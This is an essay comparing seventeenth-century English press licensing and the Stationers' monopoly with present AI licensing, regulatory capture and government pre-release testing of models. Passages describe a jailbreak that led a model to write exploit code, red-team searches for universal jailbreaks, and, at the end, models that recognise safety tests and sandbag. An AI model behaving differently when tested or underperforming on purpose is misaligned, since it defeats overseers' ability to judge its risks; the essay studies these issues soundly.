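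Comparing a model to an author makes sense because a model composes new text. In 1662 authors didn't need a licence to write, but the licenser had to approve each finished work. A legislature that followed this comparison would let the laboratory publish the weights and would regulate the model's output instead. It couldn't approve every output in advance, so it would have to rely mostly on punishment afterwards. Barthold argues in *AI and the First Amendment* (2026) that AI output is speech, not conduct, and that the government should not decide what a model may produce. Inyoung Cheong also starts from free speech but gives more weight to the audience. In Princeton CITP's *Balancing Free Speech & Safety* (2025), she argues that users have a right to information free from content that distorts their thinking, which could justify some regulation.

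Both positions leave open who is responsible. Newman discusses a 2024 Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human has made an expressive choice when a platform lets an AI tool decide what to remove. A court could imprison the writer of a seditious libel but cannot imprison a model, and after an open-weight release, the person who wrote the prompt may be untraceable.

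None of these roles covers a model that acts. *The Digital Gorilla* contrasts the press, which amplified its users' speech, with AI systems that exercise power themselves. The contrast may overstate how independent current systems are, but the breach at Hugging Face is hard to describe in terms of printing, because a printing press could not break into another business.

### When a historical analogy counts as evidence

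Press licensing can predict the effects of AI licensing only if the same cause operates in both cases, the stakes are comparable, and nobody chose the case because of how it turned out. Without these conditions, a resemblance between books and models proves little.

Yandle's causal mechanism carries over well from printing to AI, because established firms can gain from a limit on entry whatever they sell. It would apply to Jayapal's charters, but less directly to the FRONTIER Act, which would leave entry to the industry open. Howard's argument depends on a longer causal chain, in which wide access lets many people find and correct errors. He supports it with computer security, where outside experts find flaws in open software. In *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge*, the book historian Sonja Drimmer (2025) doubts the history behind such arguments. She calls the phrase in her title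 a slogan that people selling AI have adopted, and objects to treating history as a series of inventions that lift humanity to higher stages. If she is right, the benefits of cheap printing do not show that open models will bring similar ones.

Supporters of licensing usually object that the stakes are different for AI. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* points out that insurance, bonds and compensation funds assume somebody can pay for a harm after it happens, and that nobody could pay for an existential catastrophe. That is a serious reason not to infer from the end of English press licensing that punishment after the fact will be enough for AI. But Charles II, who blamed the press for much of the civil war, also believed he was preventing a catastrophe. A government's fear is weak evidence of danger, so the case for licensing AI models has to rest on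 what tests and incidents show about them.

Howard accepts high stakes for the sake of argument and still opposes licensing. If AI stops improving, he thinks, licences would be an unnecessary but tolerable burden. If it becomes the most powerful technology in history, a licensing board would decide who could build it, and everyone else would have a strong motive to steal it. Extreme stakes therefore increase the harm from a bad licensing system as well as the harm from having none. Howard also claims that developing a model cannot do harm, because models hurt nobody until someone uses them. That claim looks weaker since the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test.

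Dickinson's series is weakest in its choice of cases, because the old fears about novels, magazines and comic books all look foolish now. He allows that new laws are sometimes sensible, but to show that they usually go too far he would also have to count the warnings that proved right. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* begins with Filippo de Strata, a monk who complained to the Doge of Venice in the early 1470s that printers were flooding the market with lewd books. A reader of Transformer replied that Plato was wrong about writing but that critics of social media algorithms were essentially right. Howard mentions another warning that regulators should have heeded, the lead poisoning suffered by the inventor of leaded petrol. Companies developed less harmful alternatives only after legislators stepped in. Howard uses the story to show how long a profitable bad solution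 can last, but it also shows the harm done by regulating late.

Supporters of licensing also choose their cases, and they prefer medicines, nuclear materials and aviation. Anderljung and colleagues relied on drugs and experimental aircraft. NYU Stern has published a call to regulate frontier AI the way the government regulates drugs. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) finds a precedent for classifying AI research in the Atomic Energy Act, the US law on nuclear technology. Anderljung and colleagues also take the word "proliferation", which they use for the spread of models, from nuclear policy. Howard objects to the term because people call the copying of other software "sharing". Aviation also appears in arguments for lighter regulation. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) cites the Chicago Convention of 1944, which set common rules for international air travel, in a case for flexible rules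 made with industry.

Strict control has lasted in these fields, and most people accept it. Supporters of licensing seldom mention Wheeler's broadcasters, who kept their licences and shed their duties. The technical comparison also holds only in part. Nuclear material is scarce and hard to copy, unlike model weights. A drug company tests a medicine for a stated use, but people can put a general-purpose model to uses its developer never considered. Uranium, pills and aircraft also do not carry ideas, which makes them convenient examples for supporters of licensing and is a large part of why opponents keep returning to the press.

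## The Stationers' monopoly and regulatory capture in AI

Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes its own regulation for its own benefit. The English record is a good place to test Yandle's warning about protected markets, because petitions survive from both the guild that gained from press licensing and the printers who lost from it. The guild, the Stationers' Company, asked for many of the rules that enriched its leading members. Critics of AI licensing expect the largest AI developers to use licences in the same way. However, AI development is already concentrated in a few companies, and licensing did not cause that.

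### What the Crown and the guild exchanged

The charter of 1557 gave the Crown searchers who knew the trade. The Company's officers could search the premises of any printer, binder or bookseller "as often as they please", in the English text printed in *The History and Antiquities of London, Westminster, Southwark, and Parts Adjacent*. They could burn unlawful books or keep them for the Company's use. A book-history blog, *World book heritage 39a press control* (2020), adds that they could imprison offenders for up to three months without trial. By the same account, the Company and the Crown split a £5 fine, so the guild had a financial reason to search.

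In return, the Company's members gained control over who could print. This exclusive right was unusual, as Deazley notes, because London custom generally let a member of one guild work in the trade of another. The members then used the register to divide titles among themselves. A registered title belonged to its owner for ever, and he could sell it or leave it to his heirs. Authors could not own their books this way because they did not belong to the Company. The Company's own court punished members who broke its rules, and members had to take trade disputes there before going to any other court.

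The decree of 1586 also limited how many apprentices each member could employ. Apprentices were cheap labour, but they later became competitors. The limit protected established masters and left the Crown with fewer printers to watch.

The Crown wanted searches to find sedition, while a bookseller mostly wanted them to find pirated copies of his own titles. *Liberating the Press* (Kazan, 2023) cites Roger L'Estrange's 1663 complaint that, despite all the seditious printing since the king's return, the authorities had fined no bookseller and prosecuted only one. L'Estrange called it a conflict of interest to let the trade police itself and proposed that the king appoint surveyors of the press instead. His argument was sound, but he also gained from it, since the king gave him the new post of surveyor.

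The Stationers' Company was also divided. Booksellers wanted many printers competing for their work, and printers wanted few. In 1663 the printers asked the king, without success, for a company of their own, hinting that a monopoly would free them from having to print treason for a living. The Crown made its most explicit offer in 1684, when a new charter barred non-members from binding or selling books in London and Westminster. In exchange, the Company accepted a check on the loyalty of its governing body. Parliament annulled the charter in 1690.

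### Who owned the best-selling books

Elizabeth I protected the most profitable books outside the register, through exclusive grants called patents, some of which covered a whole class of books. London had close to 200 printers in 1577, but according to Deazley no more than ten stationers controlled the most lucrative works. Jugge, the Queen's Printer, held the patent for Bibles and official documents, Richard Tottell for law books, John Day for the ABC and the catechism, and William Seres for psalters and prayer books. Francis Flower, a gentleman with no connection to printing, held the patent for the Latin grammar and rented it out for £100 a year.

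Printers without patents complained in August 1577 of "excessive prices". Robert Bourne, whom Flower sued for infringing his patent, told the Star Chamber in 1586 that patents raised prices, lowered quality and left other printers little except ballads and trifles. In 1693 a group of independent printers, booksellers and binders again accused patent holders of charging unreasonable prices. The complainants all wanted to sell the books themselves, and their complaints do not establish how much more buyers paid. The rent Flower collected is better evidence, because he contributed nothing to the printing. The people who paid him £100 a year must have expected to earn at least that much from having no competitors.

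The printer John Wolfe led the opposition to the patents in the early 1580s. He claimed that anyone could print any lawful book, whatever the queen commanded, and went to prison for it in 1582. A commission of the Privy Council upheld the patents the next year, though the holders agreed to give up some titles to help poorer members. Wolfe then admitted his error, joined the Company and received a share in Day's patent.

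The Company also spent money on lobbying. In October 1584 it authorised its wardens to pay for an Act or any other good authority that would protect its interests. When Bourne asked in February 1586 for a common-law trial of whether the patents were legal, the Company responded by petitioning the Privy Council. The Star Chamber issued its decree in June, before any court had ruled.

That petition gave the familiar warning about heresy and treason, but it also made a serious economic argument. The first printer of a book paid the author, while a rival could copy the text for nothing, improve it and sell it more cheaply. If the law allowed this, the Stationers said, nobody would print new books. Modern copyright has much the same rationale. The argument justified protecting new works, but not one man's ownership of the Bible or of a grammar that schoolboys had used for decades.

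Parliament exempted printing when it restricted royal monopolies in 1624. By 1693 the excluded tradesmen were arguing that free printing would employ more than twice as many printers in England, and that the existing limits had driven the work to Holland. They also accused the Stationers' Company of losing inconvenient entries from its register, and patent holders of reselling books they had seized. James Harrington, who defended the Licensing Act, replied that most of the seized books were pirated and that English printers earned much more than Dutch ones because there were fewer of them. His second point supports the tradesmen's case, since readers probably paid for the higher wages.

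Kazan reports that London had 50 presses in 1695, when the Act expired, and 150 by 1705. Some of this growth came from elections. A law of 1694 required them to be frequent, and each of the nine held between 1695 and 1713 brought orders for pamphlets. Even so, a threefold rise in ten years suggests that the Act had been keeping printers out.

### Locke on the price of Latin authors

The best-known account of how the monopoly harmed readers is the philosopher John Locke's memorandum on the Licensing Act, written in the winter of 1694–95. His friend Edward Clarke, a member of Parliament, used it in the campaign against renewing the Act. More than half of it concerned ancient authors. Members of the Company claimed the sole right to print many of the Latin classics, and the Act let them keep out better editions from abroad. English scholars therefore paid more for worse books. Locke had lived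 in Holland from 1683 to 1688 and knew what Dutch printers could produce.

Locke thought it absurd for anyone to claim ownership of works written before printing existed. No London stationer had paid a Roman poet for his work, so the argument of 1586 did not apply. He had also complained to Clarke in January 1693 that the patents stopped scholars from publishing corrected texts. He had a personal interest, because he wanted his friend Awnsham Churchill to print a new edition of Aesop on good paper.

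Locke also attacked censorship in the memorandum. He objected that the Act banned "offensive" books without defining the word, and he asked whether a licenser might one day find it heretical to say that the Earth moves. He wrote that a man should be free to print whatever he could lawfully say, and answer for it afterwards. Some historians stress how much of the document deals with the book trade. Kazan replies that the complaints about trade were part of Locke's argument for free inquiry. This is persuasive, because a scholar who cannot afford or import a book is no better informed than one whose government has banned it.

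### From Stigler to Altman

The economist George Stigler published the classic theory of capture in 1971. In his model, established firms get the regulator to make rules that keep new competitors out or hold prices up. A few firms share the gain, so each has good reason to lobby, while the cost falls on many customers who each lose too little to organise. The patents of 1577 fit this model well.

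In the terms of Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory, the bishops who feared heresy were the Baptists, and the patent holders who repeated that fear to the Privy Council were the bootleggers. The theory allows the Baptists to be right. Seditious books existed, and a rule against them could be both justified and profitable. Evidence that a company would gain from an AI licence therefore does not settle whether the licence would prevent harm.

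The charge of regulatory capture against AI companies developed after Altman's Senate testimony in 2023. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, took a position similar to Altman's soon afterwards, according to Brookings. Samuel Crombie and Jack Nicastro, writing for Econlib, argue that OpenAI could protect its profits more cheaply by having the government limit new entrants than by continually improving its product. They say computing costs already make entry difficult and capture would make it "virtually impossible". Reason (2023) adds that large companies can afford both a licence and the lobbying that shapes its conditions. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* explains that incumbents come to write the rules because lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the firms they want to regulate. It says the resulting rules, though well-meaning, also protect those firms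 from competition.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan likewise argue in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that restricting advanced models to licensed companies would help only the incumbents. This is in tension with their claim that licensing is infeasible, because an unenforceable licence keeps few competitors out. Both claims could still be true if honest start-ups obeyed the rule and everyone else ignored it, which is roughly what the Stationers' critics said about printing.

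### What policy experts expect

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, investigated whether capture was happening. They count a policy as captured only if it works against the public interest and industry influence produced it. By this definition, lobbying for a good rule is not capture, and companies can capture policy by weakening rules as well as by tightening them.

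In January and February 2024 the lead author held 17 interviews with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. None of them worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. He asked what AI regulation should achieve and what the companies wanted, then showed each expert a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most. Two other team members coded the transcripts independently.

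Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that shut out competitors. Only three discussed using regulation to affect competition, and two doubted it was happening. One said that barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. The other said that developers had not yet made their products profitable, so they had no market to protect. The second reason was much stronger in early 2024 than it is now.

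Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the interviews, more than any other form of influence. For example, companies told officials that regulation would mean losing a race with China, or published voluntary safety policies that then became the starting point for legislation. Direct lobbying came up in 13 interviews, and the funding of academic research in 10. Industry had hired 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, according to a count cited in the paper. The paper also says that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

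A former congressional staffer described a motive closer to Stigler's. A large company may want the law to require what it already does, because it would then have little to spend while its competitors had to catch up. Other experts pointed to Mistral, a French start-up. Its co-founder Cédric O, a former senior official, lobbied for a provision of the EU AI Act that would exempt the company. New firms can seek favours too, as the stationer John Streater did in obtaining his personal exemption from the Licensing Act in 1662.

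Seventeen interviews, some with people recruited through referrals, cannot establish how common any of this is. The experts also reported what they believed about influence that mostly happens in private. Still, the study corrects the usual comparison with the Stationers, which focuses on strict rules for outsiders. L'Estrange complained that the Company enforced the law too weakly against its own members, which is much closer to what the experts feared from AI companies.

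The companies' conduct in 2025 and 2026 also fits that fear better than it fits a campaign for licences. Anthropic's draft bill would not require licences, and it would let the government stop a model only by persuading a judge. OpenAI and Microsoft, which both supported licensing in 2023, have since backed a public letter in favour of open weights, which make it easier for other firms to compete. Six large companies signed a White House accord that has no legal force. The trade group CCIA has argued for a single AI rulebook, which would spare its members from following different rules in different states.

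These companies may want modest rules that they can influence, or some of them may sincerely want regulation but disagree about its form. Anthropic's draft is compatible with both explanations, since it would create a binding power over Anthropic but let the company propose the conditions for using that power. None of these measures would limit the number of competitors an AI developer faces, as the 1662 cap on master printers did for printers.

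### Concentration before any licence

Some scholars, most prominently Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, think that AI may be a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. A developer pays an enormous sum to train a model and then very little to answer each question, so its average cost keeps falling as it gains customers. Those customers may also supply data that improves the next model and attracts more customers.

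Goldstein and Salib (2026) disagree in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, although they accept that few companies compete at the frontier, naming OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI. Training GPT-4 cost OpenAI over $100 million, and outside estimates for GPT-5 run to about $1 billion. But they argue that fixed costs should be judged against the size of the market. OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue for 2025, and by March 2026 its annualised revenue had passed $25 billion. A market that large can support several firms that each spend a billion dollars on training.

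Their second argument concerns companies a few months behind the leaders. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model in 2024 for just over $5 million, and V3 performed far better than GPT-4 had in 2023. The reported cost excludes earlier research, but two trends do help followers. The cost of training a model to a given standard halves about every eight months, and each further improvement at the frontier takes far more compute than the one before. A company can therefore spend much less than the leader and end up only slightly behind.

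Goldstein and Salib also doubt that user data will entrench the leading developers, because developers now improve models largely by having them practice on problems in simulated environments. They point out that Google looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017, before OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. They would not act against any market power for now, since the prospect of temporary profits encourages companies to innovate. The Stationers argued similarly in 1586, asking who would pay for a new book that anyone could copy.

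The argument is stronger for companies following the frontier than for those at it. A final training run is only part of a leading developer's spending, and the leading companies were still losing money when Goldstein and Salib wrote. In February 2026 OpenAI raised $110 billion and Anthropic raised $30 billion. A newcomer trying to match them would need investment on a similar scale.

The parallel with the Stationers is therefore weakest at the frontier. A printer in 1662 could afford a press but could not lawfully work as a master printer until a place came free, whereas a company that wants to challenge OpenAI mainly lacks money. An AI licence would also not reserve a class of work for its holder, unlike Tottell's patent, which gave him the exclusive right to print law books. Companies behind the frontier have more to fear from licensing, because they are the most likely to force prices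 down and can afford to spend much less on compliance.

The effect on competition depends largely on how the law decides who needs a licence. A rule based on capability, like the one Altman proposed, would cover a cheap model that performed as well as an expensive one. A compute threshold would exempt the cheap model if its training used little enough compute. The threshold would protect competition better, but it could also miss a dangerous model trained efficiently.

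### A compliance cost worked through

Suppose a law requires outside tests, a safety team and legal work that together cost every developer, regardless of size, $20 million a year. The table gives this cost as a share of revenue for three imaginary developers. In the last column, companies with revenue of $5 billion or less are exempt. This is a simplified version of the test that the FRONTIER Act uses for its heaviest duties.

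| Developer | Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, with exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Medium | $6 billion | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| Small | $50 million | 40% | 0% |

Without an exemption, the small developer would probably close or sell itself to a larger one. The large developer would barely notice the cost, and might even benefit overall if the law removed enough small competitors. The same $20 million is 2 percent of the cost of a billion-dollar training run but about four times the training cost DeepSeek reported for V3.

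An exemption creates a jump in cost for a company that grows past the limit. With the limit at $5 billion in revenue, the jump is 0.4 percent of revenue, too little to discourage growth. If legislators set the limit at $100 million instead, a company that crossed it would owe 20 percent of its revenue, and many would try to stay below. A high limit therefore does less damage to competition, but a small company may build a dangerous model, and the exemption would leave it untested.

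Delay, which is not in the table, has a similar effect. A review under the American AI Security Act could take up to 60 days. During that time a large developer would keep selling its existing models, but a start-up with one product would have to pay its staff while it had no income.

### Designs that make capture harder

A size threshold spares small developers the cost of testing but doesn't address the danger from their models. Legislators could instead apply the tests to every model with certain capabilities and pay for the smaller companies' tests. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested such subsidies in 2023. They would cost the public money but remove the main advantage that a fixed cost gives an incumbent.

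Independent evaluators address the problem L'Estrange identified. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) recommends outside audits under government oversight and reports of harmful incidents, so that officials can check companies' claims without drastically increasing their own staff. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would do similar work. But each developer would choose and pay its verifier, which might be lenient to keep the customer. Legislators could instead have the regulator assign verifiers and pay them from a levy on the industry.

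As surveyor, L'Estrange did not belong to the Company, but he relied on informants in the book trade to find secret presses. AI regulators similarly need people who understand the models, and most of those people work for developers or hope to. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society with non-industry funding. They also call for stronger ethics and transparency rules, and for easier access to policymakers for groups outside the industry.

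Published criteria would let a newcomer know in advance what it had to prove, which Locke thought impossible under a ban on "offensive" books. The wording of those criteria also affects competition. A law that requires a safety department organised like Anthropic's makes a small company copy Anthropic, whereas one that requires a model to refuse to help design a pathogen lets the company look for a cheaper way to comply. Some tests have to stay secret, though, because a full description could help an attacker or let a developer train its model to pass. Small developers cannot study the classified cyber test under Executive Order 14409 beforehand, while a large company that already works with the security agencies may have a fair idea of what to expect.

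## Licensers of books and testers of AI models

Under the Act of 1662, licensers had to reject books that offended against religion, the government or good morals. Nobody defined those terms, so their decisions depended heavily on who they were and how carefully they read. Today's testers of AI models have better tools. But the US government has not published the standards it applies, and in June 2026 it forced a company to withdraw two models without publishing its evidence against them.

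### The licenser at work

The Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London, whose share of the work included poetry, left most of the reading to their chaplains. One chaplain, Thomas Tomkyns, read John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, published in 1667. John Toland, in his 1698 life of Milton, says that Tomkyns suspected treason in a simile about an eclipse that frightens kings. Tomkyns still passed the poem with the simile intact. To judge a line like that, he had to guess how other people would read it.

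It is hard to tell how long authors waited for a decision. Printed licences often give the date of approval but not the date the manuscript arrived, and a refused book might leave no record.

An author who was refused a licence could cut the offending passage, try a friendlier licenser, look for a patron or print illegally. Andrew Marvell's *The Rehearsal Transpros'd* (1672), a satire arguing for religious toleration, first appeared without a licence. When L'Estrange tried to stop the second impression, the Earl of Anglesey told him that the king wanted the book left alone, and L'Estrange licensed it with small changes.

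A licenser could refuse a book without giving a reason, so he could also trade his approval for favors. The bookseller John Dunton, a political opponent of L'Estrange, claimed in 1705 that L'Estrange would overlook an unlicensed book if the printer's wife smiled at him. That is gossip, but L'Estrange's interest in the news business is better documented. According to Nipps, L'Estrange's appointment in 1663 came with the sole right to print newsbooks, advertisements and news reports of up to two sheets, so he was policing a trade in which he held a monopoly. He also took part in many of the pamphlet wars of the period, according to *L'Estrange His Life* (2011), a dissertation on his career, so he had power over the books of people he was arguing with in print.

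As Surveyor of the Press, L'Estrange was better known for raiding printers than for reading manuscripts. In October 1663 he went to the house of the printer John Twyn at about four in the morning and, by his own testimony, heard the men inside breaking up their type before they let him in. Twyn had been printing a tract that justified rebellion, and the Crown executed him for treason the following February. Treason law already covered the offence, so the prosecutors did not need the Licensing Act. L'Estrange stayed in his post until 1679, and seditious pamphlets kept appearing. His raids could ruin a printer or lead to his execution, but they did not make the rest of the trade submit manuscripts for licensing.

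### How many books had a licence

The English Short-Title Catalogue, a database of early printed books, lists almost 1,500 imprints for the Act's first year. Nipps considers this a very conservative figure, because so many cheap pamphlets have disappeared. Even that figure comes to about five publications every working day, a lot for a few chaplains, judges and secretaries to read.

Nipps relies heavily on a calendar of book-trade documents compiled by the bibliographer D. F. McKenzie and Maureen Bell. McKenzie also studied the London trade in individual years, and historians often cite him for the estimate that only about a fifth of the titles published in 1644 were in the Stationers' register, although Parliament had made entry compulsory the year before. The Elizabethan figures, such as the 42 percent for the 1580s, measure the share of registered titles that an official had licensed.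 A book could have either a licence or a register entry without the other, so neither measure gives the share of all books that a licenser had read.

Low figures might mean that printers were evading the law, or that officials did not care about most of what was printed. A ballad seller had little reason to pay for an entry if he feared neither piracy nor prosecution, and after 1662 an unchanged reprint needed no new licence. Some licences have also left no trace, because the printer left them out of the book and the signed manuscript is lost. The subjects of the unlicensed books can help separate these explanations. We would expect political and religious tracts without a printer's name if printers were evading the law, and almanacs, ballads and other harmless work with the name in place if officials were tolerating it.

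McKenzie concluded that censorship had little effect on the economy of the book trade as a whole. That may be right about the trade, but a count of printed books doesn't show what authors softened or never wrote because they expected a licenser to refuse it.

### How American officials examine a model

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release if their developers agree. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank. *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* adds that Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in 2026, and that until then the tests had carried no consequences and had not noticeably slowed releases.

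A review starts with access to the model and, ideally, its safeguards. Testers measure what the model can do and how easily a user can get past the safeguards. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes an evaluation in which the company's model searched for flaws in the web browsers Chromium and Firefox. The model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not put together a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "Critical" threshold for cyber risk in its own safety policy.

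The administration considered a 90-day review before settling on a voluntary 30-day one in Executive Order 14409, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026). The order did not make clear what would happen if a developer released a model the government disliked. The Commerce Department acted in such a case ten days after Trump signed the order.

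### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two products that run on the same model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Before the launch, American and British government testers, private firms and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. They did not find a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once.

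Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that they got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit the flaw. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model in any country. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that fast, so it switched off both models for everyone.

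Reports differ on how much Lutnick explained. News Times (2026), drawing on a copy seen by Bloomberg, says he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) says he mentioned possible use by military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries of concern. These accounts are compatible if he named a danger without giving evidence that the two models created it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) makes a similar complaint and says the company had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

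Officials said Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's warning seriously. They also said they had asked the company to hold the models back, without success, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a House committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive. When members asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter, and said they did not have to.

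Anthropic disputed the danger. It reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. If that is right, the suspension withheld only what attackers could get elsewhere. The evidence comes from a company that wanted the suspension lifted, but the government has published nothing to contradict it.

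On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him as reserving the right to change that list "at any time". A department spokesman told Fortune (2026) that officials had worked diligently to keep America ahead in AI while protecting its security, a statement that does not explain what had changed. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

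By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. It blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

The legal basis of the suspension remains doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving a foreign national controlled technology inside the United States can count as exporting it. But Fable's users receive only answers, not the weights or the source code, and the export bureau said in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release of it. Commerce could reply that foreign rivals train their own models on such answers. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before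 Lutnick lifted it.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned an open launch for its GPT-5.6 series of models. At the government's request, it instead began on 26 June with what it called a limited preview, for a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials. The Next Web (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the government approved access customer by customer, and The Stack cites Bloomberg's figure of 20 partners.

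OpenAI said publicly that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems. The government cleared a broad launch about twelve days later. OpenAI waited less than the 30 days in the executive order, but it had no published deadline to rely on.

The company had not received a letter like Anthropic's, and officials may not have needed to send one. Kessler told the House committee that developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

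### Unpublished criteria and the power to block

The White House finished its framework for reviewing AI models in August and kept it secret. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reports that the large developers have read the rules, but that the government left most open-source developers out of the preview.

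The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the government can stop a model without meeting any threshold or publishing its reasons, and that the developer has no appeal. This slightly overstates the case, since Legion Legaltech got its complaint into court. But a lawsuit is a slow remedy for a company whose model may be out of date within months, and it is harder to win when nobody has written down the reasons for the decision.

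Many critics of the process still want the government to be able to block a dangerous model. Anthropic said so in its statement protesting the order, and asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Transformer called the June decision arbitrary, but argued that private companies should not decide what risks society has to bear. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It calls on Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, subject to compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

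In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the AI policy consultant Michelle De Mooy suggests a way to protect secrets without hiding the rules. For decades, the government has published technical thresholds in export regulations, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. Officials could similarly announce which cyber abilities or how much compute would trigger a review, but keep the test questions secret. A developer would then know whether the rules applied to it, but not whether its model would pass.

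The James Madison Institute opposes the power itself and warns that future administrations will use any such chokepoint for political ends. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* raises the more specific fear that a government could hold up a model's release until the model described the world the way the government wanted. Nothing published about the June cases shows American officials doing this. The officials talked about cyberattacks and foreign intelligence.

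### China's filing system

Chinese officials screen models for political content. Since August 2023, companies have had to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, to offer the public in mainland China a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. In practice, a company waits for the regulator to accept its filing before launching. Under the regulator's Interim Measures for generative AI, services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites subversion of the state or damages national unity. The rules exempt research and internal use that does not reach the public.

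A technical standard of February 2024 turned these principles into a test. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including political offences, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Assessors put a sample of at least 1,000 to the model, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 percent of a set of permissible ones, some of which concern Chinese politics and history. A developer therefore cannot pass by building a model that avoids every sensitive subject.

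Numerical standards have not removed officials' discretion. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were testing models with their own questions, many of them about politics and President Xi Jinping. An employee of one company said its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons. The staff asked other companies what might be wrong and made adjustments by guesswork. The model passed on the second attempt, after a process that took months.

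The Chinese system is the closest current counterpart to the Act of 1662. Both require a state official's approval before publication, and in both the official looks for disloyal ideas as well as practical dangers. Large companies seem to comply with the Chinese system much better than London printers did with the Act, since they cannot run a popular chatbot in secret as a printer could run a press in a hidden room. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024. Because a model, unlike a book, keeps producing new text after approval, the regulator also requires companies to filter and monitor its output.

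### Reading and sampling

A licenser who read a book to the end knew every word the public would see, but he could miss allegory and irony, and he could only guess what readers would do with the book.

A tester of AI models sees a small sample of what a model might write. If a tester sends a model 10,000 typical requests and gets no dangerous answer, a standard statistical rule lets the tester be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If the public then sends 100 million similar requests a day, a rate just under that limit would still produce almost 30,000 dangerous answers. Attackers make matters worse because they search for the rare wording that gets a dangerous answer and share it when they find it.

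Developers try to search for weaknesses as attackers do. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and also hired human testers. It still said that no evaluation could represent every product setting, multi-step attack or real workflow. Amazon's discovery illustrates the limits of testing, since it came no more than three days after Fable's launch, although earlier testers had searched for thousands of hours.

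A model may also behave differently under test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said during safety tests that it thought it was being tested. A model that recognises a test could behave more cautiously than it would with real users, and a developer that feared being refused a licence could train its model to do badly on dangerous tasks, known as sandbagging. The nearest equivalent in print was a printer who showed the licenser one text and published another. A licenser who had kept a copy could catch this by comparing it with the published text. Comparing the weights of the tested and released models would show whether anyone had changed them, but not whether the model had behaved normally in the test.

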